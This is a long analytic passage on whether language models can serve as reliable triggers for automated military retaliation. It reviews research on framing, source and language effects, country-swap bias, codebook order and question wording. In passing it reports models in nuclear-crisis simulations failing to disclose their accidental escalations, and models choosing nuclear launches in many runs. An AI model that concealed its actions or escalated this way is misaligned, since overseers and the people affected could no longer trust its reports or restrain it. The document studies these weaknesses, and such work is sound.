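The general models in the West Africa study are far smaller than any a government would be likely to use. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested four newer Chinese systems, DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0. They wrote several headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented news events and asked the models to rate the event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with a plain headline, emotional wording with an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. In every model, the ratings for the harshest and most positive headlines about the same event therefore differed by more than a full point.

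A severity rating is related to a label but distinct from it. If "attack" depends on scale and effects, a model that judges the loss of the relay to be more severe should be more likely to answer "met". The study is limited because its emotional headlines changed a number as well as the tone, and it reports averages without confidence intervals. Framing also affected the 20 volunteers who judged how misleading the headlines were. A negative verb moved their ratings in the same direction as the models'.

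When Zhou and Zhang supplied the article along with the headline, the shift in severity shrank by 54% to 80% but persisted in every model. A trigger that reads a full report should therefore be harder to sway than one that reads a one-line alert. But the first report of an incident is often a one-line alert, and a committed agent that acts at once may have no other information.

Larger models don't all react alike to changes in wording. In one test from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a DeepSeek model threatened or used nuclear weapons in 15.8% of its answers, and in 24.0% after phrases describing an existential threat and a large payload were added. A Claude model went from 9.6% to 10.7%, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. A large payload is arguably a relevant fact and not just a change in wording, but the contrast is still a reason not to assume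 one model's sensitivity to phrasing carries over to another.

### Who is said to have written the report

In the West Africa study, adding "According to state media" or a similar attribution did not flip many more labels than neutral edits did. In other work, the nationality of a text's supposed author has had much larger effects. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model) rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics. Each text appeared once without a source and nine times with different supposed authors.

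When no source was given, the models' average agreement was generally above 90%. When the author was given as "a person from China", agreement with texts on international politics fell by 24.4 percentage points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not significant. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on the war in Gaza.

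These texts were opinions, and agreeing with an opinion is different from deciding whether an event was an attack. The source of a report can also be good evidence of its accuracy. A careful analyst would trust B's account of its own control link less than a neutral observer's, and a model that did the same would not be unstable. But in one case DeepSeek rated its agreement with a text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person would hold Beijing's view. That expectation is not evidence of whether the text is accurate. If a trigger's model reasoned this way, it could give a report less weight because its contents were surprising from someone of the author's nationality, although an admission against one's own side is often the most credible kind.

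### The language of the report

If A and B speak different languages, a trigger might receive the first account of the relay in either one. *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. It asked each question 50 times in each side's language. The estimates were lower in the attacker's language, by 34% in Hebrew compared with Arabic and by 33% in Turkish compared with Kurdish. In the attacker's language, the model was also much more likely to deny that the airstrike had happened or to describe a different event. Counting those answers as zero deaths widens the gap to more than 50%. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a check of ten airstrikes from each conflict.

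The model had to recall these airstrikes from its training data, and did so badly. Even its Arabic estimates were well above the figures in Arabic news reports. A model used as a trigger would instead read a report of a new incident that states any casualties, so this source of error should matter much less. The error could return if the report left out the number of casualties and the model guessed it from what is typical of such attacks.

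More recent work on current models suggests that the prompt's language more often changes how strongly a model favors one side than which side it favors. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the combined score was on the Ukrainian side in every language. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and weakest, at −27, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Sango has little written material online, so its score may partly reflect poor comprehension. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that older models seldom changed their position on a dispute between countries when the prompt was in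 French, Russian or Chinese instead of English.

For a borderline incident like the relay, a shift much smaller than the one between Ukrainian and Russian could reverse the label, and the direction of the shift is hard to predict. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) compared English and Turkish prompts and found that Llama 4's strategic analysis was more coercive in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was more cooperative.

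The language in which a model reasons may matter more than the language of the report, so translating every report into one language may not remove the problem. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tested the two separately, in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to use nuclear weapons. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and an instruction to reason in English, it launched in 80% of runs, which was not a significant drop from 93%. The instruction itself also had a large effect, since the English prompt led to a launch in only 40% of runs when there was no instruction about reasoning. Five of the nine models tested showed no effect of language because they launched in nearly every case. An operator who wanted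 a consistent trigger would still be wise to fix the language of both the report and the model's reasoning, and to test the exact instruction used to fix the latter.

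## Changing the countries or groups involved

Suppose an experimenter gives a model two reports of the drone strike. In one, a drone from India destroys a relay in Pakistan, and in the other, the countries are swapped. The date, the damage and the story about the lost control link are the same. If the trigger condition concerns only what the drone did, the model should give both reports the same label. If labels change more often after such swaps than after neutral edits, the country names are probably affecting them.

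A country-swap test needs parties of the same legal kind, because replacing an army with a militia can change the correct answer, as it could under the ACLED rules for the West African reports. Swapping two states should not change how an atrocity is classified, since the laws on war crimes and genocide bind both sides, whoever started the war. But it can change whether a strike is aggression or self-defence, because that depends on what came before the strike, and the names "Russia" and "Ukraine" imply a history that the report may not mention.

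### Seven models and 5,600 swaps

Abboud and colleagues ran a test of this kind on seven models from the United States, Europe and China that anyone can download. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenario templates, with 28 on war crimes, 19 on crimes against humanity, six on genocide, five on the crime of aggression and three on violations of maritime law. The scenarios take place in 2028, in towns with generic names. In one, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in "Eastville" to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the paired version, Ukrainian forces drop the bomb and Russian civilians die.

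The prompts used 32 pairs of countries. The main study used eight pairs whose forces have fought deadly clashes since 2020, such as Russia and Ukraine, and eight with serious political tension, such as China and the United States. The controls were eight pairs with no prominent recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight invented pairs, such as Estrygon and Barataria. For each scenario, the model had one of four tasks: classify the conduct under international law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the aggressor, or argue for the target. This produced 5,600 pairs of prompts, three-quarters of them in the main study. The models ran at temperature 0, with reasoning off or set to low.

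Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers in each pair. It scored their inconsistency from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions (framing, severity, argument, use of legal standards and attribution of responsibility), for a total of 0 to 15. On a random sample of answers, its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the humans).

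For countries in conflict or tension, the average score ranged from 2.87 for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.96 for Qwen3.5-122B. Every model scored higher on these pairs than on the controls. The gap was smallest for Gemma-4-31B, at 0.50 points, and largest for Qwen3.5-122B, at 2.11. All seven gaps were statistically significant.

Much of the inconsistency score appears even when the countries stay the same. Abboud and colleagues made a neutral edit that changed only the opening, to "Please consider the following scenario". In the main study, this edit produced an average inconsistency of 2.54 on a 15-point scale, while swapping the countries in the same scenarios produced 3.78, or 1.24 points more. For control pairs, the swap added 0.57 points over the neutral edit. On average, the names of countries in conflict or tension added about two-thirds of a point more than other names did.

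The scores behind that average varied widely between pairs of countries. They were highest for China and Taiwan (5.33) and for Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and lowest for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89). The two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were 1.63 and 2.43 points less consistent when China was one of the parties.

The direction of the bias is harder to establish. Claude judged that 89% of the one-sided answers about Iran and Israel favoured Israel, and that 86% of those about Russia and Ukraine favoured Ukraine. But when the experimenters hid the countries' names from Claude in a smaller sample, the share favouring Israel fell from 87% to 64%. Some of the apparent favouritism may therefore have come from Claude's judging, although hiding the names also removed background that could have helped it judge correctly.

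### From the score to the label

A trigger depends only on the label, but this score mostly measures other differences between answers. Two answers can both conclude that B committed a war crime and still get a high score because one is more sympathetic to B. The largest increase from control pairs to conflict pairs was in framing, followed by attribution and severity. Abboud and colleagues don't report how often the legal classification itself changed. Both GPT-OSS models and Gemma were least consistent on the classification task, but their answers were essays, and the score covers an essay's wording as well as its conclusion.

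In one published example, one country's forces abduct about 3,500 children from the other's communities and make them fight. When the forces were Azerbaijani and the children Armenian, Mistral-Small-3.2's answer covered genocide, enslavement and persecution. When the roles were reversed, its answer left out genocide and used the vaguer category of "other inhumane acts". Both answers classified the conduct as war crimes, so the condition "if B commits war crimes" would have been met either way. A condition about genocide might have been met only in the first case, and even that answer described the conduct as possible genocide only if the forces had meant to destroy the group. This pair scored 5.5, near the 90th percentile, so most pairs were more consistent.

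The severity ratings are closer to a label because they are numbers that don't need a judge. The ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 0.37 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.22 for controls. These differences are small, but the scenarios describe atrocities and the median rating was 10 out of 10, so the names had little room to affect the ratings. The same bias could change more labels for borderline incidents like the drone strike, but nobody appears to have measured this.

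### When the model doubts the report

In 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other, for example by answering that the events had not happened or that one of the parties was not a state. The rate was 14.2% for Qwen3.5-397B and at most 2.8% for the other five models. A model used to trigger retaliation would not trigger it after rejecting the report of an attack. If the model rejected reports of attacks by B as implausible, B could carry out a real attack and escape retaliation, while a country with a worse reputation would not.

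Refusals can have the same effect, depending on what the software does when the model returns neither "met" nor "not met". Qwen3.5-122B refused outright for only one of the two countries in 18.0% of pairs, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 7.9%. GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of individual prompts, but it usually refused both versions, which helped give it the lowest inconsistency score of the seven models. Refusing both versions treats the two countries equally, but the model would be useless as a trigger whenever it refused.

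These percentages cover all four tasks, so they are not rates of missed attacks. The tasks include requests to defend an atrocity, which a model may refuse for reasons unrelated to whether the report is true. A response can also question the premise and still give the same label. When Yemen dropped the 2,000-pound bomb in the scenario, Qwen3.5-397B's response objected that Yemen's forces have no such capability, then analysed the case as a hypothetical and reached the same legal conclusion as for Saudi Arabia.

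The rejections seem to depend on how well a scenario fits what the model already knows. When Abboud and colleagues moved the events from 2028 to 2023, which the training data covers, Qwen3.5-122B's one-sided rejections rose to 27.8%. When they told the models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate, Qwen's inconsistency score fell by 1.08 points. A trigger's operator could add the same instruction. It would help the model take an unexpected attack seriously, but it would also discourage the model from questioning a false report.

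### Where the preference comes from

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word in a large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human ratings and similar methods. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) investigated which stage introduces preferences between countries by comparing the base and chat versions of seven small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from seven developers in the United States, France and China.

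Their 79 scenarios include border skirmishes, cyber attacks and airspace incursions. In one, which resembles the drone incident, one country's military aircraft enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, while the second says the incursion was deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China in the first prompt and the other country in the second, whereas a model that merely tends to answer "A" will give the same letter both times. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed as they should. Bladon and Bent also balanced which country came first and which one started the incident.

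The preference scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks one country over the other. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. As a base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. After post-training it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved two of the other three Chinese models towards China and one, Yi, slightly away. It moved all three Western models away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

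In six of the seven cases, the shift matched the developer's side. With seven models, that could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The study better supports the more limited claim that post-training can create a strong preference that was not measurable before. A base model might still have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't detect, and the study doesn't show whether Alibaba intended the result. It suggests that the operator of a trigger should test the exact model in use, since a new version may have different post-training and different biases.

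Qwen favoured China about as strongly in procedural disputes, including those about airspace and borders (+3.09), as in disputes about politically sensitive subjects such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes (+3.10). But the question was which side was more justified, while a trigger depends on whether an attack happened. A model can judge B more justified and still agree that B attacked A. The preference would matter most under a condition that includes justification, such as "if B attacks A without provocation".

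Bladon and Bent also had the models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, which changed the results in different directions. Qwen's preference for China shrank to +0.84, and its final choices were almost evenly divided because it tended to pick whichever country came second. Gemma's preference against China grew from −1.01 to −4.65, and it sided with China in about 29% of its answers. A trigger that reasons before answering therefore needs to be tested separately.

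### Language and instructions

The prompt's language had a less consistent effect than post-training. The French-made Mistral's score for favouring France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. The two scores are not strictly comparable, though, because the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9% in English, but 60% in French. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China, but Qwen moved the other way, to +1.92. Translating only the scenario into Chinese raised Mistral's score on China from −3.02 to about zero, while translating only the question raised it to −1.09. An operator would therefore have to consider the language of both the trigger condition and the report.

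Chinese prompts also moved all seven base models towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81, and the shifts in the chat models were not reliably larger. This suggests some of the language effect comes from the pre-training text. Chupilkin proposes a similar explanation for his results on the war in Ukraine. Models' answers were relatively more favourable to Russia in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). He suggests wartime messaging may have entered the training text, but he did not trace any of it there.

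*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* reports that swapping the countries' names had a large effect, while changing the prompt's language made little difference. The test used 109 historical events, such as the Korean War. Each model read a neutral description and two national viewpoints, then chose one viewpoint or said that both were right or both wrong. On events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time. When the experimenters attached each viewpoint to the wrong country, it rejected both 43% of the time, compared with never when the viewpoints had no labels. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share rose from 5% to 76%. Rejecting both is reasonable here, since a Chinese argument labelled as American misstates history, but a model used in a trigger might also reject a true report that contradicts its expectations. These percentages come from only 14 events,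 with three runs each.

Simply asking for fairness did not remove the preferences. GPT-4o-mini still chose the American view 83% of the time when the prompt asked for an unbiased answer. In the post-training study, the instruction "Answer as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved" reduced Qwen's preference for China from +3.09 to +1.37, still odds of about 4 to 1.

Instructions to take a side had a much larger effect. All four models in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* chose the Chinese view more than 92% of the time when the prompt told them to answer as a Chinese patriot. A defence ministry whose prompt begins "You protect the people of A" might unintentionally get some of this effect. Stating the user's nationality did much less. When Abboud and colleagues presented the user as a law student from one of the two countries, the answers shifted slightly towards that country on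 balance, and the shift was significant for only one of the seven models.

### Is a country's record evidence?

On March 25, 2026, a Ukrainian drone flew into Estonia from Russia and struck the chimney of the Auvere power station. Nobody was hurt, and the commander of Estonia's forces was fairly confident that the drone had carried explosives, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Estonia's foreign minister said that the drone "was not directed at Estonia". In May, after a NATO jet shot down another Ukrainian drone, Ukraine apologised for "unintended incidents" and accused Russia of diverting Ukrainian drones electronically, as Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports. Estonia also blamed Russia. Its defence minister said that nothing in the wreckage gave reason to doubt Ukraine's account, according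 to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

If the drone had been Russian, Estonia would probably have been much slower to call the strike an accident. This difference is defensible as sound reasoning. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a strike was deliberate, given the evidence, are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the strike was deliberate than if it was an accident. If the damage and the story about the control link fit both explanations equally well, the odds don't change. With invented prior odds of 1 to 99 for a friendly country and 1 to 1 for a rival with a history of sabotage, the probability of hostile intent is 1% for the friend and 50% for the rival. A model that gave both the same probability would be ignoring relevant information. Abboud and colleagues accept that some of the disparities they found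 may reflect this kind of background knowledge rather than favouritism.

Many trigger conditions, however, do not depend on intent. If the condition is "if a weapon launched by B's forces destroys property in A", the drone strike meets it whether B is a friend or a rival. A model that labels the rival's strike "met" and the friend's "not met" has added an exception for friends that the condition does not contain. Neither A's government nor B's could learn of that exception by reading the condition.

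The Estonian case shows a drawback of that kind of consistency. An agent bound to retaliate against any country whose drone damaged Estonian property would have had to strike Ukraine after one of its drones damaged a chimney, which nobody in Tallinn appears to have wanted. Someone who writes a condition about the act alone has to accept such outcomes or add an exception for accidents, which would make intent relevant again.

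| Trigger condition | Does B's record matter once A knows that the weapon was B's? |
|---|---|
| "If a weapon launched by B's forces destroys property in A" | No |
| "If B commits an armed attack on A", judged only by scale and effects | No |
| The same condition, with intent as one factor, as the United States prefers | Yes, as evidence of intent |
| "If B's forces demonstrate hostile intent" | Yes |
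| "If B attacks A" | Only if "attacks" implies intent |

B's record and capabilities can matter under any of these conditions before A knows whose weapon it was. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* reports that after a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia in May, officials there did not publicly confirm its origin for several days. The objection that Yemen has no 2,000-pound bombs would also be a good reason to check a report, but not to return "not met" after investigators had confirmed the strike.

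Where the record does matter, a model's version of it may be unreliable. Bladon and Bent repeated their test with invented countries, which have no record that could justify ranking one above another. Qwen rated Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, most favourably and Bretherland, which sounds English, least favourably. Mistral ranked Bretherland first and rated Zhaodong well below neutral.

A record can also contain accidents that were misread as deliberate. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play opposing states in simulated nuclear crises, and accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models did not disclose these accidents, and their opponents treated them as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, Gemini wrote that its opponent had "escalated beyond their stated intent in four of the last five turns". Gemini's suspicion was understandable, since Claude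 had not disclosed the accident. But once a model has counted one accident as aggression, it is more likely to judge the next one deliberate too.

Officials in the Baltic states had more evidence than Ukraine's name. The Kyiv Independent notes that each incident happened during Ukrainian strikes on targets inside Russia. On the night of the Auvere strike, Ukraine was attacking the Russian port of Ust-Luga, less than 50 kilometres from the power station. An operator who considers intent relevant could include such facts in the incident report, then swap only the countries' names. If the label still changed, it would be harder to argue that the model was using the name as evidence of intent.

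## Changing the definition or the question

The condition "if B attacks A" is also part of the prompt, and A's government chooses its wording. It could leave "attacks" undefined, define it in a sentence or attach several pages of rules. The government also has to turn the condition into a question for the model, such as "Did B attack A, yes or no?" or "Do you agree that B attacked A?" The model's answer can rightly change when the definition does, but it should not change when the same question is merely reworded. The best evidence on definitions comes from event coding, and the best evidence on question wording comes from disputes over insurance contracts. None of these studies tested a condition for retaliation.

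### What a fuller definition improves

He and colleagues used PLOVER, a scheme for recording who did what to whom. The model reads a news text with two parties marked and chooses one of 15 categories for what the first party did to the second, from agreement and aid to threats, coercion and assault. Small differences in wording can change the correct label, which is "threaten" if an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, "protest" if he stages it, and "yield" if he ends it after negotiations.

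Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did this task with three prompts, each more detailed than the last. The first listed only the category names, and the second added a short definition of each. The third also included examples and rules for cases that are easy to confuse, such as counting the sending of peacekeepers as aid, not as mobilising troops.

He and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of events the model put in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of events belonging there that the model found):

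F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of reports contains ten assaults, and the model finds eight of them but also labels eight other events as assaults. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.62. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

On 1,033 examples, the models' mean macro-F1 was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with the fullest codebook, which worked best for every model. Most of the gain came from fine distinctions. When He and colleagues scored only whether the model separated cooperation from conflict, the score rose from 0.893 to just 0.914.

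A trigger also has only two answers, but the line between them is in a different place. Destroying a relay is clearly not cooperation, and the difficulty is deciding whether it is an attack or something less. That distinction is closer to the ones on which the fuller codebook helped. However, an older system that compares the text with short hypotheses and works through a decision tree was more accurate than putting the codebook in a prompt, scoring 0.824.

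### Reversing the order of the definitions

He and colleagues then tested 312 of the examples with the codebook's entries in reverse order but their wording unchanged. The models ran without random sampling. On average, 21.2% of the labels changed with the fullest codebook and 25.5% with the short definitions. Telling the models to reason step by step didn't help, since 25.6% of the labels then changed.

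Reversing the order hardly changed accuracy. With the fullest codebook, accuracy was 61.9% in the original order and 62.5% in reverse, because the reversal changed about as many labels from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The two versions still produced different labels for roughly 66 of the 312 events, so an operator who compared only their accuracy would have wrongly thought them interchangeable.

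As with the ACLED categories, only some of these changes would affect a trigger. These are mainly changes into or out of "assault", and perhaps "coerce" or "mobilize" if the trigger's condition is broad. He and colleagues don't break the 21.2% down by category, so the share that would have fired a trigger is unknown.

A second dataset has 253 events and only two labels, cooperation and conflict, so any changed label switches from one to the other. Swapping the order of the two entries changed 13.6% of labels with the fullest codebook and 15.3% with the short definitions. Order effects therefore don't seem to be confined to neighbouring categories. But the software counted any answer it couldn't read as "conflict", so some of these changes may be formatting failures. Conflict in PLOVER also includes accusations and protests, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a trigger would reverse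 its verdict on an attack. The result still gives an operator reason to test whether explaining "met" before "not met" in the prompt affects the verdict.

### The definition or the everyday word

Codebooks often give familiar words special meanings. One American project that counts protests includes rallies in support of a person or policy, while another coding scheme expressly excludes them. A model that has learned the usual meaning of "protest" from millions of texts might apply it to both projects and ignore their definitions. It could also ignore a careful definition of "attack" written by A's lawyers.

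*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) introduces tests of whether models follow the definitions they are given. In the generic-label test, the experimenter replaces each category's name with a placeholder such as LABEL_1 and leaves the definitions alone. A model that relies on the definitions should do nearly as well as before. In the swapped-label test, the experimenter pairs each name with another category's definition, and the model should follow the definition even if the resulting label looks odd. Halterman and colleagues ran a version in which the definition of a threat carried the name "aid". The correct label for a sentence about North Korea threatening to shell a Christmas tree was therefore "aid", but the model answered "threaten".

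With placeholders for category names and the fullest codebook, the models in He and colleagues' study had a weighted F1 of 0.519. (Weighted F1 gives common categories more influence.) Models given one worked example per category but no definitions scored 0.152, so the models can use definitions when the names are uninformative. With swapped names, the score fell to 0.081, and a model that ignored the definitions and relied on the names would score near zero.

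He and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that a familiar name overrides its definition. They renamed only the headings of the entries. Under the instructions at the top of the prompt, a "protest to request" still counted as "protest", and some definitions still mentioned other categories by their old names. The swapped prompt therefore contradicted itself, and a model that followed the old names was still following part of the prompt. The placeholder prompt had the same problem to a lesser degree.

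Halterman and Keith ran both tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Both models did worse with placeholders and with swapped names. Entries in this codebook also mention other categories by name, so the same caveat may apply.

Another of their tests avoids the problem. They added an exclusion to a category's codebook entry, saying that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added a remark about supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present, and it passes only if it answers correctly for all four combinations of with and without each addition. Both models did poorly. This test is more relevant to retaliation than the swapped names are, because a definition of "attack" is likely to contain exclusions,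 such as one for accidents. However, elephants are an odd subject for a news report, and a model might handle a sensible exclusion better.

Halterman and Keith also tested Mistral with parts of the codebook removed. It scored best with the full codebook, at a weighted F1 of 0.53. But once they had removed most of the other guidance, removing the definitions too improved the score. They suggest that the model was not fully following the definitions. In a sample of its answers, they found it choosing categories whose names appeared in the text. It labelled one event a "rally" because the word was in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

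Halterman and Keith show the model all the categories at once because a model given only the definition of "assassination" might apply that label to a drone strike, even though the full codebook has a separate category for assassinations by drone. This is a hypothesis, but in their preliminary tests, asking about one category at a time was no more accurate. A trigger's prompt covers only one category by design. If it defines an attack but not an accident or a border incident, the model may label those as attacks too.

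All of these models are small, and most date from 2024. Large current models may follow definitions much better, but nobody appears to have run these tests on them with a definition of "attack". Training on human-coded examples helped the small models a great deal, raising Mistral's score on the Pakistani events from 0.53 to 0.82. But that training used about 21,000 examples, and a government is unlikely to have that many coded cases of drones destroying relays.

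### Nine ways to ask one question

When the meaning of a word in a law or contract is disputed, American judges often ask how an ordinary English speaker would understand it. In 2024 a federal judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots such a question in a case that depended on whether a contractor's work was "landscaping". He reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing and so can predict how people use words. A trigger that leaves "attacks" undefined relies on a similar idea. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of research on how models discuss language, objects that learning how people use a word is different from being able to describe that use when asked.

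Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested the idea by asking in nine ways about each of 138 invented disputes based on real insurance policies, such as whether a satellite navigation device is a car "accessory". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and 14 that anyone can download, with up to 70 billion parameters. To remove random variation, they read off the probabilities of the possible first words instead of sampling an answer.

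For each combination of model and dispute, they noted which of the nine wordings gave the minority verdict. The table shows their counts as shares of the 2,070 combinations. The questions about the relay are adapted from theirs, which were about whether a policyholder was covered.

| The question, applied to the relay | How often it gave the minority verdict |
|---|---|
| Did B attack A, yes or no? | 9% |
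| Did B attack A, no or yes? | 13% |
| Did B not attack A? | 24% |
| Do you agree that B attacked A? | 24% |
| Choose: (A) B did not attack, (B) B attacked | 24% |
| Choose: (A) B attacked, (B) B did not attack | 39% |
| Do you disagree that B did not attack A? | 44% |
| Do you agree that B did not attack A? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that B attacked A? | 61% |

All nine wordings gave the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations, five of which were GPT-4's. In most disputes, GPT-4 gave one verdict for seven or eight of the wordings and the opposite for the rest. By the formula used earlier for pairs of runs, two wordings picked at random would disagree 31% of the time for GPT-4. The rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to follow instructions was 44%, not far below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

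Much of this probably has little to do with the meaning of "accessory". Language models have long had trouble with negation, and even people stumble when asked whether they disagree that something did not happen. Some of the small models also gave the same answer whatever the facts, and a model that always says "yes" will contradict itself when the question is reversed. Under the plainest question, six of the 15 gave one verdict in at least 127 of the 138 disputes.

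An operator can avoid those problems by asking a plain question and never changing it. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models gave the same answer to all five remaining wordings only 33% of the time. Those five include "yes or no" and "no or yes", which a human lawyer would treat as the same question.

### Comparison with people, and with newer models

Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of about 30 people per insurance dispute, collected in an earlier study. GPT-4, when asked the plain yes-or-no question, came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the policyholder was covered (R² = 0.60). Even with a cut-off chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict in only 83% of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have been right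 in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4 was nearly certain that her "escape of water" insurance covered the damage, but only 17% of people agreed.

Whether 83% is good depends on the alternative. Martínez (2025), whose work Purushothama and colleagues discuss, found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items from real American cases. He considers this encouraging because the courts agreed with laypeople no more often. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

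Agreement with ordinary people may not be the right standard for retaliation, because "armed attack" is a legal term. That agreement still matters if B's leaders rely on the ordinary meaning of the condition to work out what would provoke A.

Newer models seem to be steadier. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested GPT-5 on similar disputes, in a follow-up described by Purushothama and colleagues. With reasoning switched on, the model was relatively robust to changes in the question, though its answers still did not track people's well. The worst figures in the table are therefore probably out of date for the models a government would use now, but the follow-up used fewer wordings and was still about insurance.

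Choi (2025) studied the same problem by having Claude 3.5 paraphrase whole scenarios. He produced 2,000 versions of each of five contract disputes, then compared the probabilities that models gave to the two possible readings. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found considerable sensitivity to wording across several models and training methods. His approach tests far more wordings than nine fixed questions can, but it covers very few disputes, and some paraphrases changed the text substantially, which makes it harder to be sure that the content stayed the same.

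*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which is more optimistic about models as legal interpreters, objects that Choi measured how widely the answers spread, not how often the verdict changed. At temperature 0, whether the verdict changes depends on whether the answers fall on both sides of 50%, not on how widely they spread. The nine-question study is more useful here because it counts verdicts.

*Generative Gap Filling* adds that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so lawyers can choose when to be sceptical. The designer of a committed agent's trigger would have to decide beforehand how much uncertainty should stop the agent from acting.

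### One answer to a question that has several

A newer model could answer "met" for the relay under all nine questions and every paraphrase, and so pass these tests, while people still disagreed about whether the drone attacked anything. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this "ambiguity collapse", which occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model adopts one, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people would normally settle the meaning. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

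The word "attack" is ambiguous because it has separate meanings, such as the UN Charter's "armed attack" and the Geneva Protocol's act of violence. It is also vague, because even within one meaning there may be no exact amount of damage at which the word begins to apply. A fuller definition can remove the ambiguity fairly easily, but removing the vagueness requires thresholds, and a threshold can put two nearly identical incidents on opposite sides.

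One of their examples is an Iowa school district that asked ChatGPT which library books depicted "sex acts", to comply with a state law. The Bible contains passages that could count. When the model answers yes or no, the user can't see that the case was borderline or why. A trigger that returns "met" for the relay leaves out the same information.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not think consistency would solve this problem. They discuss an experiment in which, in 85% of scenarios, several AI judges disagreed about what benefits humanity. The experimenters wanted to reduce the disagreement by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that reasonable people differ, and say that unanimous judges might have been more troubling because they would have made one reading look like the only one.

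*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) offers some evidence that models understate disagreement. It put 25 questions about what is reasonable to people and to models. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less than people's. They also favoured governments and companies more, though it's hard to say what that would mean in a dispute between two governments. If models are this similar to one another, five of them could all give the same verdict on the relay even though people disagree about it.

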